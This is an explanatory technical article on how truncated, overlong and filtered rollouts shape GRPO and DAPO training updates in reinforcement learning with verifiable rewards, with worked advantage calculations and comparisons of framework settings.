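# Truncated, overlong and filtered rollouts: how they change the reward a language model is trained on

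## How a rollout's score becomes a training update

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to a problem, and the program, called the verifier, marks each one right or wrong. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the right ones more probable and responses like the wrong ones less probable. Developers use the method mainly for mathematics and programming, where the verifier can check a response against a known answer or a set of tests.

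A verifier's score goes through several processing steps before it becomes a training update, so a response's effect on the model can differ a good deal from what one would expect from its score alone. Every training run limits response length and needs a rule for responses that hit the limit. The rule may count such a response as wrong, subtract a penalty from its score, or leave it out of the calculation. Some training systems also discard problems on which all the responses got the same score.

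The best-known versions of these rules come from *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at ByteDance Seed, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. When they first trained Qwen2.5-32B with a standard algorithm, it scored 30 points on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The Chinese company DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same starting model. The researchers suspected that published reports had left out critical training details. Their own algorithm reached 50, and they released it with their code and data.

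### From a prompt to a group of scores

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one. A response generated this way during training is a *rollout*. It ends when the model produces an end-of-text marker or when the software cuts it off at the *length limit*. A rollout cut off at the limit is *truncated* and may well lack a final answer for the verifier to check.

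Length limits vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) used a limit of 1,024 tokens, while Yu and colleagues allowed 20,480. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation lists a default of 256.

The verifier then gives each rollout a *verifier score*. In DAPO the score is +1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and −1 otherwise. Yu and colleagues rewrote their problems to have whole-number answers, which are easier to compare. For example, a problem with the answer 11 − 2√6 was changed to say that the answer has the form k − m√n and ask for k + m + n, so the verifier only has to check whether the answer is 19.

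Developers can add other terms to this score, such as a bonus for a required format or a penalty for length. The verifier score plus these terms is the *shaped reward*. By default, Hugging Face's trainer adds up the outputs of the user's reward functions, applying any weights the user sets, before it compares rollouts.

### Comparing a rollout with its group

The comparison follows Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually trains a second model of about the same size to estimate the expected reward, which serves as the baseline for judging a rollout. GRPO instead samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Because the result depends entirely on how a rollout compares with the others in its group, practitioners often sample far more rollouts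 per prompt than they would with PPO, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Shao and colleagues sampled 64 per question, and Yu and colleagues sampled 16.

The outcome of the comparison is the *advantage*:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here G is the number of rollouts in the group, R_i is the shaped reward of rollout i, and "mean" and "std" are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of a rollout's tokens if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. When each response gets a single reward, every token in the rollout has the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the answer.

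Take a group of four rollouts with verifier scores +1, +1, −1, −1 and no added terms. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. In this case the scores and the advantages happen to coincide, which is probably one reason why people run the two together. (The numbers depend on a small convention. verl, the open-source framework on which DAPO runs, uses a standard deviation that divides by G − 1 instead of G, and its advantages for this group are about ±0.87.)

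The advantages equal the scores only when the group is evenly divided. If only one of the four rollouts is correct, its score is still +1 but its advantage is +1.73, and each wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.58. If three are correct, each has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero. When a fraction p of the group is correct, a correct rollout has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one has −√(p/(1−p)). A single correct answer among sixteen therefore has an advantage of about +3.87, nearly four times the advantage it would have in an evenly divided group.

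Researchers disagree about whether this amplification is desirable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* that when nearly all responses in a group are right or nearly all are wrong, dividing by the small standard deviation can inflate the update and make the model overemphasise extremely easy or hard problems. In their experiments, removing the division made training more stable and effective when rewards were highly concentrated, as on easy data. Hugging Face's trainer has a setting to turn off the division, so two runs with identical scores can have different advantages.

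Scoring answers 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1 does not change the advantages as long as nothing else enters the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the same formula with scores of 1 and 0, and the group of four would still have advantages of +1, +1, −1, −1. The scale matters once the developer adds a penalty, because a deduction of 0.5 is a quarter of the distance between right and wrong on the ±1 scale but half of it on the 1/0 scale. The sample configuration in NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* includes a conversion from the 0-to-1 scale to the ±1 scale, next to the settings for its length penalty.

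### From the advantage to the update

The training algorithm now has to combine the advantages of many rollouts, each thousands of tokens long, into one adjustment of the model. DAPO does this by maximising the following objective (software usually minimises its negative, the *loss*):

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\ c_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right]$$

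$$\text{where}\quad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{p_{i,t}(\theta)}{p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}}\quad\text{and}\quad c_{i,t}=\min\big(\max(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}),\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\big)$$

The symbols are as follows:

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and 𝔼 for the average over prompts and over the groups sampled for them.
- n_i is the length of rollout i in tokens, and N is the total number of tokens in the group's G rollouts.
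- p_{i,t}(θ) is the probability that the current model gives to the t-th token of rollout i, given the prompt and everything before that token.
- p^old_{i,t} is the probability that the model gave the same token when the software sampled the rollout.
- ρ_{i,t} is the ratio of these two probabilities.
- Â_i is the advantage from the previous formula.
- c_{i,t} is the same ratio after clipping, and ε_low and ε_high set how far it may move. Clipping replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε_low to 1 + ε_high with the nearest end of that range.

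DAPO's objective includes only groups in which some, but not all, of the rollouts are correct. It also leaves out the penalty in the original GRPO objective for drifting away from the model's starting point, because Yu and colleagues considered this restriction unnecessary for models that learn to reason at length.

Clipping keeps any one round of rollouts from changing the model too much. With DAPO's values of 0.2 and 0.28, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by more than 28 percent, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20 percent. Clipping has no effect at the first gradient step after sampling, because the current model is still identical to the sampling model. But Yu and colleagues split each round of 8,192 rollouts (512 prompts with 16 responses each) across 16 successive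 gradient steps, so the model has already changed before it trains on most of the rollouts.

The fraction in front of the sums determines how much each token counts. Suppose the three shorter rollouts in the group of four have 2,000 tokens each, and the fourth, which is wrong, has 10,000. Each of the group's 16,000 tokens has a weight of 1/16,000 in the objective, so the long rollout makes up 62.5 percent of the total weight. The original GRPO objective averages within each rollout first and then across rollouts. It would give the long rollout 25 percent, like any other, and each of its tokens a fifth of the weight of a token in a shorter one. Yu and colleagues changed this because the original weighting failed to effectively penalise the gibberish and repetition they often found in very long responses, and could also keep the model from learning useful patterns in long, high-quality ones.

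The formula in the paper divides by the number of tokens in one group, but the "dapo" loss in Hugging Face's trainer divides by the number of active tokens in the whole accumulated batch, so a token's weight also depends on responses to unrelated prompts. A token is active if it has a one in the mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens count. The code in nano-verl's *Recipe*, a guide to running DAPO, averages the loss over the active tokens. A token with a zero in the mask has a *loss weight* of zero, whatever its advantage.

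### Four quantities that share a name

Researchers and software documentation use the word "reward" loosely for at least four quantities: the verifier score, the shaped reward, the advantage, and what the rollout finally contributes to the update. This last quantity is the *training signal*, which is the advantage multiplied by the loss weight. For the 10,000-token rollout in the example, the verifier score is −1, the shaped reward is −1 if there are no added terms, and the advantage is −1. The training signal is −1/16,000 for each token, or −0.625 for the rollout as a whole. The corresponding figure for each of the two correct rollouts is +0.125. (Clipping can still cancel the contribution of individual tokens, so the training signal is a rollout's contribution before clipping.)

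Code, like conversation, often uses these names loosely. The function in verl that computes the GRPO advantage first adds up a rollout's rewards and stores the sum in a variable named `scores`. It then subtracts the group mean, divides by the standard deviation and writes the result back into the same variable, so it returns the advantage under the name `scores`. The terms are more clearly separated in AgentScope's *trinity.trainer.verl.utils module*, which documents another training framework and lists separate statistics for scores, rewards and advantages.

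Shao and colleagues had already made the underlying distinction in 2024. They describe a training method in terms of its data, its reward function and an algorithm that turns the reward into a "gradient coefficient", the number that sets how strongly training reinforces or penalises a response. Their comparison of GRPO with a simpler method, online rejection sampling fine-tuning, shows how much depends on that conversion. The simpler method trains on the correct responses, all with equal strength, and ignores the wrong ones. Given the group with scores +1, +1, −1, −1, its coefficients would be 1, 1, 0, 0, whereas GRPO would push the two wrong responses down. In their experiments GRPO performed better, which they attribute to its varying the coefficient. (Their GRPO runs took rewards from a trained reward model, so the comparison did not hold the scores fixed.)

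### Where each change acts

The operations on truncated and overlong responses intervene at different points along this path.

| Operation | What it changes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a truncated rollout as a failure | Verifier score | The rollout enters the comparison as a wrong answer and lowers the group's mean |
| Penalising length | Shaped reward | The verifier score stays the same, but the rewards that the group comparison uses shift |
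| Masking a truncated rollout | Loss weight | The score and the advantage can stay on record, but the rollout's own tokens contribute nothing |
| Dropping a group with identical scores | Membership of the batch | All of the group's rollouts disappear before the update, and rollouts for other prompts take their place |

DAPO's published algorithm runs the group filter directly after scoring. It keeps sampling prompts until enough groups pass, then computes advantages and updates the model.

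These differences matter when judging whether training rewarded a particular behaviour. Yu and colleagues report, for example, that at the start of training their model almost never went back to check its earlier reasoning, and that it clearly did so later. Training logs usually contain verifier scores, but a high average score among the rollouts in which the model re-checks a step would be fairly weak evidence that training reinforced the habit. Some of the +1 scores may come from groups in which every rollout was correct, and those groups had no effect on the model. Some of the −1 scores may belong to truncated rollouts that a mask removed from the loss, so training never discouraged what they contained. One needs the training signal to tell whether re-checking was reinforced, but even that signal applies to the whole rollout and cannot separate the re-checking from everything else in the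 response.

Papers describe these operations, and anyone with access to a run's code and configuration can look them up. Swift's *DAPO*, a documentation page for another training framework, lists `overlong_filter` as the parameter for excluding truncated responses from the loss and `dynamic_sample` as the one for filtering groups. Hugging Face's trainer uses the "dapo" loss by default, but that choice only determines how the software averages over tokens. Masking truncated responses is a separate setting, `mask_truncated_completions`, which is off by default, so the name of the loss doesn't show whether a run used masking. Nor do the scores, since a truncated rollout with a score of −1 looks the same in a list of scores whether the setting was on or off.

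## Truncated responses scored as failures

The final answer to a mathematics problem usually comes at the end of a response, so when the length limit cuts a response short, the verifier often has no answer to check and scores the response as wrong. This often requires no special rule. In *DAPO*, for example, the reward of −1 applies to missing answers as well as wrong ones.

The score therefore depends on whether the response was correct and whether it ended in time. Suppose a model can solve a certain kind of problem in two ways. A careful method is right 90 percent of the time if the model has room to finish, but only 60 percent of attempts finish within the limit. A quick method always finishes and is right 60 percent of the time. If success scores 1 and anything else scores 0, and finishing is independent of being right, the careful method averages 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the quick method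 averages 0.60. Training will favour the quick method, even though the reward function has no length term.

The limit still favors the quick method after rewards are compared within a group. If the model uses each method half the time, 57 percent of its rollouts succeed. In a large group, a success then has an advantage of about +0.87 and a failure about −1.15, so the average advantage is −0.06 for careful rollouts and +0.06 for quick ones. Without the limit, the averages would be +0.35 for careful rollouts and −0.35 for quick ones, so the limit reverses the direction of the update. DAPO's token weighting would shift the update further against the careful method, because it gives long rollouts more weight and truncated rollouts are as long as the limit allows.

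The result depends little on the independence assumption. If every careful attempt that would have gone wrong was also truncated, all the finished attempts would be correct, and the careful method would score 0.60, which is only a tie. If the wrong attempts all finished, it would score 0.50.

*PAEC* (2026), which proposes a training method for reasoning models, describes this effect as a possible "implicit selection pressure" against very long responses. In its experiments, about a tenth of responses hit the length limit at the start of training, and fewer did later. Some developers write the same pressure into the reward explicitly. *Think Smart, Not Hard* (2025), a paper on audio language models, tests a "truncation reward" that gives 1 to a correct response within a length threshold and penalizes any response beyond it, even a correct one.

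### A short limit with no length reward

Researchers who want more concise reasoning models usually add a length term to the reward. They often also train with a much lower token limit than the model had before, so it is hard to tell which change shortened the responses. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, isolated the effect of the limit by training with about 4,000 tokens and a reward of 1 or 0 for correctness alone.

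They started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model whose developers had raised its response limit in stages from 8K to 16K to 24K. They ran standard GRPO with a 4K limit for 500 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per prompt. They compared it with three methods that control length explicitly (LAPO-I, ThinkPrune-4k and L1-Max), which started from the same model and used the same limit. The table gives average response length in tokens and average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

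| Model | Length, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics | Length, general | Accuracy, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5,118 | 52.37 | 4,416 | 37.44 |
| Plain GRPO, 4K limit | 3,775 | 53.61 | 2,496 | 36.55 |
| LAPO-I | 4,127 | 53.29 | 3,331 | 37.77 |
| ThinkPrune-4k | 4,004 | 53.35 | 3,127 | 37.62 |
| L1-Max | 1,828 | 48.04 | 2,242 | 37.22 |

Plain GRPO shortened responses by 26 percent on mathematics and 43 percent on general reasoning, a larger reduction than with two of the three methods designed for that purpose. The largest cut was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where responses fell from 4,860 tokens to 1,515 and accuracy dropped by about three points. None of the comparison runs used plain GRPO with a longer limit, so it isn't clear from the table how much of the shortening would have come from further training alone. Further training probably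 doesn't account for most of it, since the result closely matches the incentive to avoid truncation.

Accuracy held up at first, then fluctuated and gradually declined later in the run. The table doesn't show this because its figures come from one checkpoint, chosen for the best balance of accuracy and length on AIME 2024. AIME 2024 is also one of the five mathematics benchmarks, and excluding it reduces the gain in average accuracy from 1.24 points to 0.30. The evaluation also stopped responses at 8K tokens. The starting model averaged 6,755 tokens on AIME 2024, so it probably reached that limit fairly often, and some of the trained model's gain there may come from finishing more of its answers.

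Wang and colleagues suspect that truncation caused the later instability, because a truncated response scores zero even if its reasoning is largely correct. To see how often this could happen, they took responses of up to 8K tokens from the starting model, cut them to 4K and rescored them with the same verifier. About 29 percent of the previously correct responses failed, and most of these had lost only the boxed final answer or the last few steps.

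This is good evidence that a short limit causes many sound responses to be scored as failures, at least early in training. The evidence linking those failures to the later instability is weaker. In plain GRPO, the entropy of the model's predictions (roughly, how varied its choices of token are) dropped quickly. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that sets the advantage of selected reasoning steps to zero. One version did this only in correct rollouts, leaving the penalty on truncated ones in place, and still kept entropy from collapsing. Doing it in failed rollouts as well raised average accuracy from 53.90 to 54.54, so the penalty does seem to do some harm, but it may not be the main cause of the instability.

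### Noise, or part of the task

Yu and colleagues argue in *DAPO* that the default score is noise because it can punish sound reasoning purely for its length, which may confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) offers some support. It reports that accuracy on hard mathematics benchmarks rises with the allowed length, which suggests that the steps beyond a cutoff are often useful.

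The effect of scoring truncated responses as failures is only partly noise. Chance matters near the limit, where a response that ends ten tokens early can score +1 and an almost identical one that needs ten more tokens scores −1. But the scoring also consistently favors finishing early, so the careful method's disadvantage in the earlier example would remain however many rollouts one averaged. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the limit is for. If users will run the model under the same limit, a truncated response is useless to them, and the quick method is better, with 60 correct answers in every hundred attempts against 54. If the limit only saves computing power during training, the model learns to avoid a method that would work well later.

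Reinforcement learning researchers ran into this problem well before language models. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes tasks that have a real time limit from tasks where the limit is only a convenience for training. In one example, a small grid has a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in another. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and episodes end after three steps. A standard agent learned to head for the nearer goal, but an agent trained with a correction for the artificial cutoff learned to head for the more valuable one.

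The correction, called *bootstrapping*, adds an estimate of the rewards the agent could still have earned after the cutoff. With it, a simulated hopping robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. For tasks with a real limit, Pardo and colleagues recommend telling the agent how much time remains. When told the remaining time, their hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but would have made it fall if the episode had continued. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later reported that bootstrapping at time limits significantly improved results on other simulated walking tasks, particularly those where agents often reached the limit.

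For years, the standard software made it easy to confuse an episode that had truly ended with one that had been cut off. OpenAI Gym, a widely used interface between agents and their environments, returned the same flag, `done`, in both cases. It recorded the reason in a separate field, which many programmers overlooked. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at the cutoff, could expect further rewards worth 50, and discounts the future by a factor of 0.99. The correct learning target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, but code that treats `done` as a true ending uses 1. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a common learning algorithm) handled the difference correctly in July 2022.

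Gym 0.26 and its successor, Gymnasium, replaced `done` with two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`. The developers rejected designs that would have let old code run unchanged, because users would then have had no prompt to fix it. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains that a limit inherent to the task counts as termination, while a limit imposed from outside counts as truncation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. Treating the finish as termination lets a driver cross the line on course for a crash without penalty, whereas treating it as truncation means the driver should approach the line as though the race will continue.

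GRPO cannot apply the older correction directly because it has no second model to estimate future reward. Developers have to either choose a score for the truncated rollout or mask it out of the loss.

Some training methods give truncated successes a score between failure and full success. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a coding agent, gives 1 for a completed success (sometimes less if it is very long), 0 for a failure and 0.5 when the agent solves the task but hits a limit on context, turn length, number of turns or time. Partial credit is possible here because an agent can produce a working solution before it stops, whereas a truncated mathematics response often contains no answer. In a group of four with scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the GRPO formula gives the truncated success an advantage of about +0.30. If it scored 0 instead, its advantage would be −0.58.

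### When the limit changes

A score of 0 or −1 for a truncated response means the model did not give a correct answer within the token limit, so the score's meaning changes whenever the developer changes the limit. A 6,000-token response with a correct final answer fails under a 4K limit and passes under an 8K limit. Many training runs, including DeepScaleR's, change the limit partway through.

If a longer limit lets 95 percent of the careful attempts in the earlier example finish, the careful method's average score rises from 0.54 to 0.855 before the model has learned anything new. Training then starts to favour the method it had been discouraging. Someone comparing average scores across the two stages could easily mistake the increase for better reasoning.

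The model may also have no way to tell that the limit has changed. Pardo and colleagues point out that knowing the elapsed time is enough for an agent as long as the limit stays fixed. A language model's input includes everything it has written so far, so it has some basis for judging how much of a fixed limit it has used. When the limit changes, the same position in a response leaves a different number of tokens, and the model can adapt only through further training unless the prompt states the new limit.

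The meaning of a score can change even under a fixed limit, because the share of truncated responses changes as the model learns. If truncation falls from 10 percent to 2 percent while half of all finished responses remain correct, the average score rises from 0.45 to 0.49 only because the model finishes more often.

### How software identifies truncated responses

To separate these effects, one has to know which responses were truncated. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* checks the last token of each response and counts the response as truncated if that token is neither the tokenizer's end-of-text marker nor the padding token (a filler that brings responses to equal length). It doesn't pass the result to the reward functions, so a developer who wants to score truncated responses differently has to write a separate test.

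The last-token test works well for a model that always ends its responses with the same marker. But some models can stop on any of several markers, and the trainer checks for only one, so it treats a complete response that ends on a different marker as truncated. With masking on, the trainer would then remove that response from the loss, even if it is correct.

Tool use can cause the opposite error, in which the trainer counts an interrupted rollout as finished. A model that calls a calculator or a search engine typically ends its turn with the same end marker it uses after a final answer. The trainer limits the number of rounds of tool calls, and if the model makes another call after the last permitted round, the rollout stops there. Its last token is an end marker, so the trainer treats it as complete, although the model never received the tool's result and may not have given an answer.

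The trainer normally gives tool output tokens a zero in the mask because the model didn't write them. But if adding the output would bring the conversation to the model's maximum length, the code cuts the rollout to that length and marks the remaining tool tokens with ones. Unless masking of truncated responses is on and applies to the rollout, those tokens enter the loss as if the model had written them, and a low score can then lead training to discourage the tool's text.

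## The soft penalty on overlong responses

Scoring truncated responses as failures doesn't penalize a response that finishes just under the limit. With a limit of 20,480 tokens, a correct response of 20,000 tokens scores +1, the same as a correct response of 2,000. To steer the model away from very long responses, *DAPO* adds a penalty that starts before the limit and grows with length. Yu and colleagues call it *soft overlong punishment*.

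### The formula and its values

For a response of n tokens, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{length}}(n)=\begin{cases}0, & n\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-n}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<n\le L_{\max}\\[4pt] -1, & n>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

L_max is the length limit, and L_cache is the size of a buffer just below it. DAPO adds the length penalty, R_length, to the verifier score. Yu and colleagues set a desired length of 16,384 tokens and a buffer of 4,096, for a limit of 20,480. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens. Each further token lowers the reward by 1/4,096 of a point, so the penalty reaches one full point at the limit.

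The paper's wording is less precise than its formula. In the text, the penalty starts when a response exceeds the "predefined maximum value", and the "expected maximum length" in the settings is 16,384 tokens, but L_max in the formula has to be 20,480. Setting L_max to 16,384 would start the penalty at 12,288 tokens.

| Response | Verifier score | Penalty | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, up to 16,384 tokens | +1 | 0 | +1 |
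| Correct, 18,432 tokens | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, 18,432 tokens | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Truncated at 20,480 tokens, no answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The truncated response gets its penalty from the middle line of the formula, which equals −1 at exactly 20,480 tokens. The last line applies only to responses longer than L_max, so it matters only if a developer sets L_max below the length at which generation stops.

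On this scale a correct response always scores higher than a wrong one, because the penalty can lower a correct response only to 0 and a wrong one never scores above −1. Going from 16,384 to 18,432 tokens lowers the reward by half a point, while a correct answer scores two points more than a wrong one of the same length. So before rewards are compared within the group, the extra tokens raise the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 25 percentage points.

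The penalty leaves the jump in reward at the limit unchanged. A correct response that ends just short of 20,480 tokens gets a shaped reward of about 0, and a response cut off before its answer gets −2. Without the penalty, they would get +1 and −1, so the gap is two points either way. The penalty also lowers the reward for sound reasoning that is cut off, although Yu and colleagues objected to the default score because it punishes such reasoning. If the penalty reduces noise, it probably does so indirectly, by getting the model to finish earlier so that fewer responses reach the limit.

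### What normalisation does to a small penalty

Suppose all G rollouts in a group have the same verifier score, and one of them runs into the buffer and loses d points. The group's mean falls by d/G. The long rollout is then d(G−1)/G below the mean, and each of the others is d/G above it. The standard deviation is d√(G−1)/G, so the advantages are

$$\hat{A}_{\text{long}}=\frac{-d(G-1)/G}{d\sqrt{G-1}/G}=-\sqrt{G-1},\qquad \hat{A}_{\text{other}}=\frac{d/G}{d\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}}$$

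The size of the penalty cancels out. With 16 rollouts, the long one has an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others has +0.26, whether the penalty was 0.01 or 1. These are the same advantages that one wrong answer and fifteen correct ones would have. (With verl's version of the standard deviation, the values are −3.75 and +0.25.)

A penalty can therefore look negligible in a training log and still have a large effect. A response of 16,425 tokens is 41 tokens into the buffer and loses about 0.01. If one response in every group of 16 did this, the average penalty would be about 0.0006 per response. In each group whose scores were otherwise equal, training would still push that response down as hard as if it were the only wrong answer. The negative advantage would apply to all of its tokens, including the 16,384 before the buffer.

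The cancellation breaks down only for extremely small penalties, because software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 0.0001, a response one token into the buffer has an advantage of about −1.4 instead of −3.87. The penalty has no effect when every rollout receives the same penalty, as happens on problems where the model runs out of room every time. If all 16 responses are truncated without an answer, each gets −2 and every advantage is zero.

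DAPO's filter removes groups with equal verifier scores before the update, so these groups reach the update only when no such filter is used. In groups with both correct and wrong answers, the size of the penalty matters again, and so does the number of correct answers. The next table gives examples for groups of 16. Every rollout not described as long or truncated stays below 16,384 tokens.

| Group | Rollout | Shaped reward | Advantage without penalty | Advantage with penalty |
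|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 correct, 8 wrong; one correct rollout has 18,432 tokens | The long correct one | +0.5 | +1.00 | +0.54 |
| 15 correct, 1 wrong; one correct rollout has 18,432 tokens | The long correct one | +0.5 | +0.26 | −0.70 |
| 1 correct, 15 wrong, of which 6 truncated | The correct one | +1 | +3.87 | +3.00 |
| Same group | Each finished wrong one | −1 | −0.26 | +0.33 |
| Same group | Each truncated one | −2 | −0.26 | −1.00 |

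In the evenly divided group, the penalty roughly halves the long correct response's advantage. In the group with fifteen correct answers, the same response has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely even though it is correct. If no other rollout has a penalty, this happens whenever the correct response loses more than 2w/(G−1) points, where w is the number of wrong rollouts. With one wrong rollout among 16, the threshold is 0.13 points, which the penalty reaches about 550 tokens into the buffer. With eight or more wrong rollouts, the threshold is above 1 point, which is more than the penalty can subtract. The same penalty therefore becomes stricter as the model improves and fewer rollouts are wrong.

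A developer may well want this, because if fourteen other rollouts solved the problem in fewer than 16,384 tokens, the long solution was probably longer than necessary.

The result for the group with one correct answer is harder to justify. The nine responses that finished with a wrong answer have positive advantages only because six others scored even lower, and training therefore reinforces them. Their advantages add up to 3, which equals the advantage of the single correct response. In a group of 16 with one correct answer, finished wrong answers have positive advantages once three responses are truncated. This could easily happen on hard problems early in training, when the model rarely succeeds and often reaches the length limit.

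### Without division by the standard deviation

If the developer turns off the division, the advantages stay proportional to the penalty. In a group with otherwise equal scores, the long rollout has an advantage of −d(G−1)/G and each of the others has +d/G. For 16 rollouts and a penalty of 0.5, these are −0.47 and +0.03. For a penalty of 0.01, they are −0.009 and +0.0006, so the effect on the model is correspondingly small.

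Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warns that without division by the standard deviation, the size of the update depends on the raw scale of the rewards. In a group whose rewards differ only because of the penalty, doubling the penalty then doubles its effect, whereas with the division on, doubling it would change nothing. The documentation also describes an intermediate option from Liu and colleagues' work, which subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In a batch with a fairly even mix of correct and wrong answers, that standard deviation is close to 1 on the ±1 scale, so a small penalty stays small. If nearly every response in the batch has the same score, the division amplifies the penalty again.

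Neither setting changes the sign of an advantage, which depends only on whether a reward is above or below the group's mean. Without the division, the long correct response in the group with fifteen correct answers still has an advantage of −0.34, and the finished wrong answers in the last group still have +0.25.

### How training frameworks implement the penalty

The recipe in nano-verl's documentation reproduces verl's code for the penalty. The code subtracts the buffer size from the maximum response length to get the expected length. If a response is longer than that, the code divides the excess by the buffer size and multiplies the result by a `penalty_factor`. With the sample settings (a maximum length of 20,480, a buffer of 4,096 and a penalty factor of 1.0), it gives the same values as DAPO's formula.

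According to the explanation above the code, the penalty grows from zero as a response exceeds `max_response_length` by 0 to 4,096 tokens. With the sample settings, that range is 20,480 to 24,576 tokens, which no response can reach, so the penalty would never apply. The code instead starts the penalty at 16,384 tokens, which is presumably right because it agrees with the paper.

The code also doesn't stop the penalty at −1. This doesn't matter if generation stops at the reward code's maximum length. If generation could continue to 24,576 tokens while the reward code still used a maximum of 20,480, a response that reached the generation limit would lose 2 points instead of 1. On the ±1 scale, a correct response would then get −1, the same as a short wrong one. Setting `penalty_factor` to 2 would produce the same tie at 20,480 tokens.

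NVIDIA describes the penalty inconsistently in the documentation for NeMo RL, its training framework. In the sample configuration of NVIDIA's DAPO guide, the comment beside the buffer length of 4,096 reads "Threshold before penalties apply", which, taken literally, would start the penalty at 4,096 tokens. The comment beside the penalty of 1.0 reads "Penalty per excess token", so a response of 18,432 tokens would lose 2,048 points. The guide's list of parameters instead starts the penalty at the maximum length minus the buffer and makes it proportional to the excess. The reference page for the function itself, *nemo_rl.algorithms.reward_functions*, describes penalties for responses that exceed the maximum length. Both pages refer readers to the DAPO paper, and only the parameter list fits the paper's formula, so 1.0 is most likely the penalty at the maximum length, not the penalty for each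 excess token.

Other frameworks offer the same kind of penalty under other names. *Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO)* (Zeng, 2025) documents AReaL's version, in which the buffer is a number of tokens "at the tail" and a separate factor sets the size of the penalty. AgentScope's *trinity.common.rewards.dapo_reward module* combines the mathematics verifier and the penalty in one reward function.

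| Framework | Size of the buffer | Size of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| verl | `overlong_buffer.len` | `overlong_buffer.penalty_factor` |
| NeMo RL | `overlong_buffer_length` | `overlong_buffer_penalty` |
| AReaL | `overlong_tokens` | `overlong_penalty_factor` |
| Trinity (AgentScope) | `cache_length` | `penalty_factor` |
| ms-swift | `soft_cache_length` | Fixed at 1 in the formula |

In ms-swift, the penalty is a separate reward function, `soft_overlong`. Swift's *DAPO* page gives the paper's formula, including the floor at −1. The page's recommended settings include only this reward function, so the user has to add one for correctness, or the model would train on length alone. How much length matters then depends on the scale of the correctness reward. If that reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, a correct response that ends right at the limit gets a total of 0, the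 same as a short wrong one.

The recommended settings also exclude truncated responses from the loss, so the penalty can directly discourage only responses that finish inside the buffer.

The 4,096-token buffer in those settings suits a limit like DAPO's. But ms-swift takes L_max from the maximum completion length by default, and if a developer also sets that to 4,096, the buffer covers the entire response. A response of 1,024 tokens would then lose 0.25 points, and one of 2,048 would lose 0.5. Nearly every rollout would have a different reward, and in a group where every answer is correct, the advantages would depend only on length, with shorter responses ranked higher.

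### Whether rescaling comes before or after the penalty

Reward scaling in NeMo RL can also change the penalty. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, it clamps each reward to a source range and then maps that range linearly onto a target range. With the DAPO guide's conversion to the ±1 scale, a reward below 0 is first raised to 0 and then mapped to −1.

The guide does not give the order in which reward scaling and the length penalty run. The order makes a considerable difference if the verifier scores answers 1 and 0:

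| Response | Scaling, then penalty | Penalty, then scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 18,432 tokens | +0.5 | 0 |
| Correct, ends at 20,480 tokens | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, 18,432 tokens | −1.5 | −1 |
| Truncated, no answer | −2 | −1 |

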